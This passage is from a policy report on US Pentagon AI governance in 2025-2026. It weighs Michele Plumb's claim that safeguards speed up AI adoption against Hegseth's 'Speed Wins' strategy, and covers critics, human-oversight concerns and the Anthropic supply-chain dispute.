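The public can also see less, because DOT&E's unclassified annual reports, which describe problems with major weapons, were no longer on its website by 31 July 2026.

The CDAO continued at least some of its work on testing. In May 2026, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* described Ender's Foundry, a project meant to speed up simulation and testing with AI. The CDAO now has the same boss as the Test Resource Management Center, which manages test ranges, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. That could make it easier to arrange the range time Plumb said Alpha-1 would need.

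The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy leaves less time for testing. It calls for deploying new frontier models within 30 days of their release and sets up a board that can waive testing rules not required by law. Kane and Chaudhry support removing needless barriers but think DoD lacks the staff and methods to evaluate models that fast. They want Congress to fund independent test centers that would compare each new version of a model with human analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* makes a similar proposal for the CDAO, with benchmark tests throughout a model's life and red-teaming before deployment.

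Congress has already authorized some of this. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 provided for a testing sandbox, a team from several offices to evaluate AI, and a subcommittee to settle who is accountable for overseeing it. By August 2026, the deadlines for all three had passed, and DoD had set up none of them.

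## Plumb's claim that responsible AI is also faster AI

In an October 2024 speech to allied defense officials, Plumb called the choice between responsible AI and rapid AI "a false one", and she has kept making the argument since leaving the Pentagon. She thinks good safety rules get a system into service sooner. Many defenders of such rules say only that they are worth some delay, so Plumb's claim is stronger and could more easily be wrong.

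### Brakes and trains

"Better brakes make faster trains," Plumb said in her 2026 interview with Park Place Technologies. A driver has to be able to stop before the next station or red signal, so a train's safe speed depends on its brakes. Suppose a train must stop within 1,000 meters. If its brakes slow it by half a meter per second every second, the driver can go about 70 miles per hour. With brakes twice as strong, the limit is about 100 miles per hour.

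Plumb compares governance to a brake. It lets an organization know that its AI is doing what people want and nothing they don't want. Managers who expect to catch unwanted behavior in time can switch a system on earlier.

The idea circulated in the Biden administration. Ben Buchanan, the president's special adviser on AI, also used railroads as an example in December 2024 remarks that The Cipher Brief (2024) published. He said early railroads had many accidents until the companies and the government worked out safety standards, and then trains went faster.

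Better brakes help a train go faster only if stopping distance limits its speed, not if the engine is weak or the track is blocked. The analogy also assumes that the brakes are off most of the time, but a form that every project must fill in is more like a brake that is always partly on.

### Four reasons safeguards might save time

Plumb has given several reasons for her claim over the years, some better than others. Delivering a system early saves no time if nobody uses it, and when she released the GenAI Toolkit, Plumb argued that troops have to trust AI before DoD can use it more quickly.

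For example, the US military effectively took its Patriot missile batteries offline for the rest of the 2003 invasion of Iraq after they shot down a second friendly aircraft, as Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security recounts in the center's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). But the operators had trusted the Patriot too much before the accidents. People can quickly adopt an unreliable system if it seems good, and a language model that writes confident prose seems very good. So careful developers benefit from trust only when users can tell a reliable system from an unreliable one.

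Plumb's second reason is that clear limits free people to experiment. At CSIS, she described this as "responsible risk taking" and talked about giving people "left and right limits". On a firing range, those limits mark the area a soldier may shoot into, so a soldier who knows them doesn't have to ask before every shot. Similarly, a logistics officer who knows which data is safe to put into a chatbot can start using it right away without consulting a lawyer.

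As evidence from business, Plumb said the chief investment officer of a large bank had told her that the bank was keeping AI out of many investment decisions because it couldn't show what data went in and out. This is only one anecdote, but it is relevant to her claim because a lack of controls held back the bank's use of AI.

Limits have to be specific to work this way. The five ethical principles are too abstract to help the logistics officer much, and Trump rescinded the more concrete White House framework of 2024.

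Plumb also wants every risk to have an owner. She told Park Place that the "gray area of amorphous risk is really the enemy of progress". If someone objects only that a maintenance chatbot is "a security risk", the team can't fix the problem and no official can accept the risk. If the objection is that contractors could read where aircraft are parked, the team can remove the locations and ask a particular official to accept the remaining risk. Plumb said the answer is often yes once the team has reduced the risk. Even a no is useful, because the team can stop and work on something else.

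This depends on what the owner stands to gain or lose. A commander whose superiors reward quick deployment will tend to accept risks, including some that fall on soldiers or civilians who have no say. Naming an owner makes the decision faster and easier to trace, but not necessarily better.

Her remaining reason is early security review. At IBM, Plumb's first conversation about any new AI tool is with the chief information security officer, and she said she worked the same way at the Pentagon. She thinks teams often put off this conversation because they hope good results will win over the security staff. The person who wants the product then ends up arguing with the person responsible for security, and someone either accepts a big risk or cancels the project. Teams that start early can make many small fixes while they build.

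### When early review pays for itself

The early-review argument is the easiest to check with numbers. A team saves time when the review takes less time than the rework it can expect to avoid:

time saved = (fall in the chance of rejection × weeks of rework) − weeks of review

A hypothetical project has a 40% chance of failing its final security review, and failure would mean 26 weeks of rework. An early review would take two weeks and cut the chance of failure to 10%. On average, it would avoid 30% of 26 weeks, or 7.8 weeks, of rework. Less the two weeks of review, the team would save 5.8 weeks.

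A simpler project might have a 10% chance of rejection, which early review cuts to 5%. The expected saving in rework is only 1.3 weeks, so the review adds 0.7 weeks overall. With these figures for review and rework, the chance of rejection has to fall by about eight percentage points for the review to save as much time as it takes.

These numbers are invented, and small changes to them affect the result. If the first team can fix a failure in two weeks, early review takes more time than it saves. If early review means waiting eight weeks for a reviewer, it is slightly slower overall even when it could prevent 26 weeks of rework. Long waits are quite plausible at DoD, given how few people oversee responsible AI there. But a team that keeps building during the review may lose almost no time.

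For early review to save time, the official who gives final approval also has to accept the earlier work. Plumb knows nearly everyone on IBM's security team by name, but a DoD project may have to satisfy officials on several networks who have never met its engineers. Kane and Chaudhry write that an authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months, and that accepting one from another part of DoD often still means redoing the whole review. Early review should be very valuable when a rejection can cause that much delay.

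The formula leaves out harm. If a senior official overrules the security staff and fields the system anyway, the project avoids its 26 weeks of rework and looks fast, but the system still has the weakness. Security approval also doesn't cover accuracy, so a team could follow all of Plumb's security advice and still field a bad product.

### Where the trade-off is real

Plumb's claim is most convincing when a safeguard prevents a longer delay than it causes. That is likely when a system is complicated and would be expensive to rebuild, or when people are holding back because they don't know what the rules allow. It is less likely for a simple tool that a team can repair in an afternoon.

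Some safeguards have a drawback no matter how early a team plans for them, because they forbid a useful application. Suppose 40 drones will reach a ship in 60 seconds, and a rule says that an operator must confirm each target. If each confirmation takes five seconds, the operator can approve only 12 shots, and the other 28 drones get through. A better design might shorten the confirmation time, but at some point the navy has to choose between keeping the rule and protecting the ship. Directive 3000.09 permits either choice because it does not require a person to approve each shot.

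Testing can involve the same kind of choice. A commander may have a strike to plan tonight and an untested program that estimates civilian casualties. The program might do better or much worse than a tired staff officer. If the rules require testing first, the commander has to plan without the program, and nobody will know whether that was the right decision. There may be excellent reasons for such a rule, even though it doesn't make planning faster.

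Plumb's argument is mostly about how soon a system enters service. Once in service, the system may also speed up decisions in combat, and safeguards that help it enter service sooner can slow those decisions.

### From "false dichotomy" to "speed wins"

After leaving office, Plumb stressed urgency more. In April 2025 she warned that the United States could lose its technological lead to China unless it developed and deployed AI faster, according to Defense One's *'All hands on deck' moment in the US-China AI race* (2025).

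Plumb made the same argument in an article with Horowitz that August. They blamed a "false dichotomy" between fast adoption and responsible use for making it harder to get AI beyond the pilot stage. They wanted DoD to "push the go button", for instance by using AI to draft contracts in hours instead of weeks.

The CDAO's move into the research and engineering organization prompted the article. Plumb and Horowitz thought the military would take the move as a sign that AI was still an experiment. They also expected the office's work to get stuck in the ordinary budget and administrative process, though Pentagon officials had promised that the move would add no new layers of review. This part of the article is about rank and bureaucracy, and someone could agree with all of it without thinking that safeguards save time. The article's main success story, the CJADC2 command system, is also limited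 as evidence that they do, because much of its speed came from putting operators and engineers in the same room.

Plumb and Horowitz also wrote that worries about military AI sometimes delayed its adoption. They thought people with these worries misjudged DoD's guardrails, including human oversight and accountability, which they said the Trump administration had "embraced".

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed the Pentagon's new AI strategy, a memorandum to senior leaders (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told them that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. Plumb had said that DoD did not need to choose between speed and responsibility, but Hegseth treated them as alternatives and chose speed.

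He also gave "responsible AI" a different meaning. His paragraph on it is about keeping out models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military use. He ordered the CDAO to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy. The paragraph doesn't mention testing, unintended consequences or the ability to switch a system off.

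Still, Hegseth kept much of Plumb's method. He wanted small teams, a single accountable leader for each major project, and experiments in which operators give feedback within days, most of which she would probably recognize. But he did not keep its outer limits. He listed testing and authority to operate among the areas where DoD must remove "blockers", and his new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in law. In a speech that month he called such barriers "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

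Plumb and Horowitz were too optimistic, though not entirely wrong. When they wrote, both Directive 3000.09 and Biden's 2024 memorandum were in force. The directive still applies, and Trump's June 2026 replacement for the memorandum requires AI that people can monitor and correct. Plumb and Horowitz were also trying to talk the administration out of a decision, which may have led them to read its policies generously.

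Hegseth's choice has a serious argument behind it. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports the view of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that DoD has historically deployed too little AI. If a useful tool waits 18 months for approval, troops do without it for that time. By then the approved model will be out of date, and newer ones are often more reliable. Delay can therefore be dangerous too, and an office that counts only accidents will overlook that danger.

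Hegseth's strategy applies the same ranking of risks to chatbots for three million staff and to AI agents that help carry out strikes, which may be a mistake. A bad answer from a chatbot may waste ten minutes, so it makes sense to release one early and fix it later. It is much harder to justify the same ranking for a strike. Plumb's view that standards should vary with the use accounts for this difference better.

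Removing barriers has not clearly sped up DoD's AI work so far. The strategy set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its seven main projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that DoD had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status. The reasons aren't public, so the missed deadline doesn't prove that more safeguards would have helped.

### Critics who think speed is the danger

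Other critics say Hegseth's strategy went wrong by making speed the goal. In *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, argue that the strategy treats safeguards as liabilities and measures success by the rate of deployment, not reliability. They also object that it has no detailed guidance on the laws of war or on leaving Congress time for oversight.

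They overstate the point about measurement. Hegseth asked for monthly figures on deployment speed, but he also told the CDAO to measure "mission impact" and to base future funding largely on usage and impact. A system that never works should do badly on impact, but one that works most of the time and occasionally kills the wrong people might do quite well, so their worry still holds.

Their historical argument applies beyond Hegseth. American commanders expected electronic sensors to transform the war in Vietnam, but the Viet Cong found simple countermeasures. In the 1991 Gulf War, officials and contractors promoted laser-guided weapons as needing one bomb per target, but congressional auditors later found that each target destroyed had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions. Abou-Elias and Hartung fear that AI will help the military hit targets quickly without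 making anyone think harder about why it chose them, and good safeguards on AI don't settle whether the military should hit those targets.

Combat speed can also weaken the human oversight that Plumb relies on. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that short decision times and people's tendency to defer to machines turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". Kane and Chaudhry cite a report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at about 10%, which would mean it wrongly flagged roughly 3,700 people, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report. If the report is broadly right, a person was involved in every decision but had no real chance to catch the mistakes.

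Plumb and Horowitz, by contrast, write that AI can make military decisions in combat faster and more accurate, and that the tools developed for CJADC2 are accurate and transparent enough to save lives. That could be true, but confirming it would require published error rates from realistic conditions, and DoD has released very few. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that DoD has sharply cut back its work on weapons testing and on the risk of civilian harm while expanding its use of AI. It also considers the Biden administration's rules inadequate, so it wouldn't consider a return to Plumb's approach sufficient.

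Scharre is closer to Plumb. In *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, April 2026), he argues that the military needs new rules so that its tools "reliably work in the chaos of combat". He approves of the Pentagon's drive to remove bureaucratic obstacles but wants it to speed up testing too. He writes that "speed without reliability is worthless" because troops won't use AI they don't trust.

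A month earlier, Scharre had called it a "fallacy" to think that policies or ethical worries were holding back military AI. He blamed bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change. If he is right, Hegseth won't gain much time by scrapping safety rules. Scharre's argument also slightly weakens Plumb's claim, because even excellent safeguards won't get a project fielded much sooner if purchasing is what holds it up.

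Scharre gives another reason safeguards might help. After Google pulled out of Project Maven, DoD's program for analyzing drone video, the Pentagon consulted AI scientists about their concerns. The ethical principles that followed helped repair the Pentagon's relations with the people whose technology it needed, and Scharre thinks they also improved how the military used AI.

### The Anthropic dispute

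In 2026 DoD disagreed with another supplier, this time over who should set the limits. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that DoD was pushing four leading AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in DoD systems a supply chain risk. DoD then ordered Claude removed within 180 days, although US forces were using it in the campaign against Iran.

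Early planning couldn't have settled this, because the two sides disagreed about whether certain uses should be available at all. Scharre thinks officials who answer to the public should set the rules for military AI, and that companies may decline to sell on those terms. He also agrees with AI companies that language models aren't reliable enough to make life-and-death decisions on their own. Kane and Chaudhry also see problems with letting companies set the rules, but they say DoD's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge.

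The courts have split. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation violated Anthropic's right to free speech (Mealey's, *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld DoD's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote that, given its past behavior, it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).
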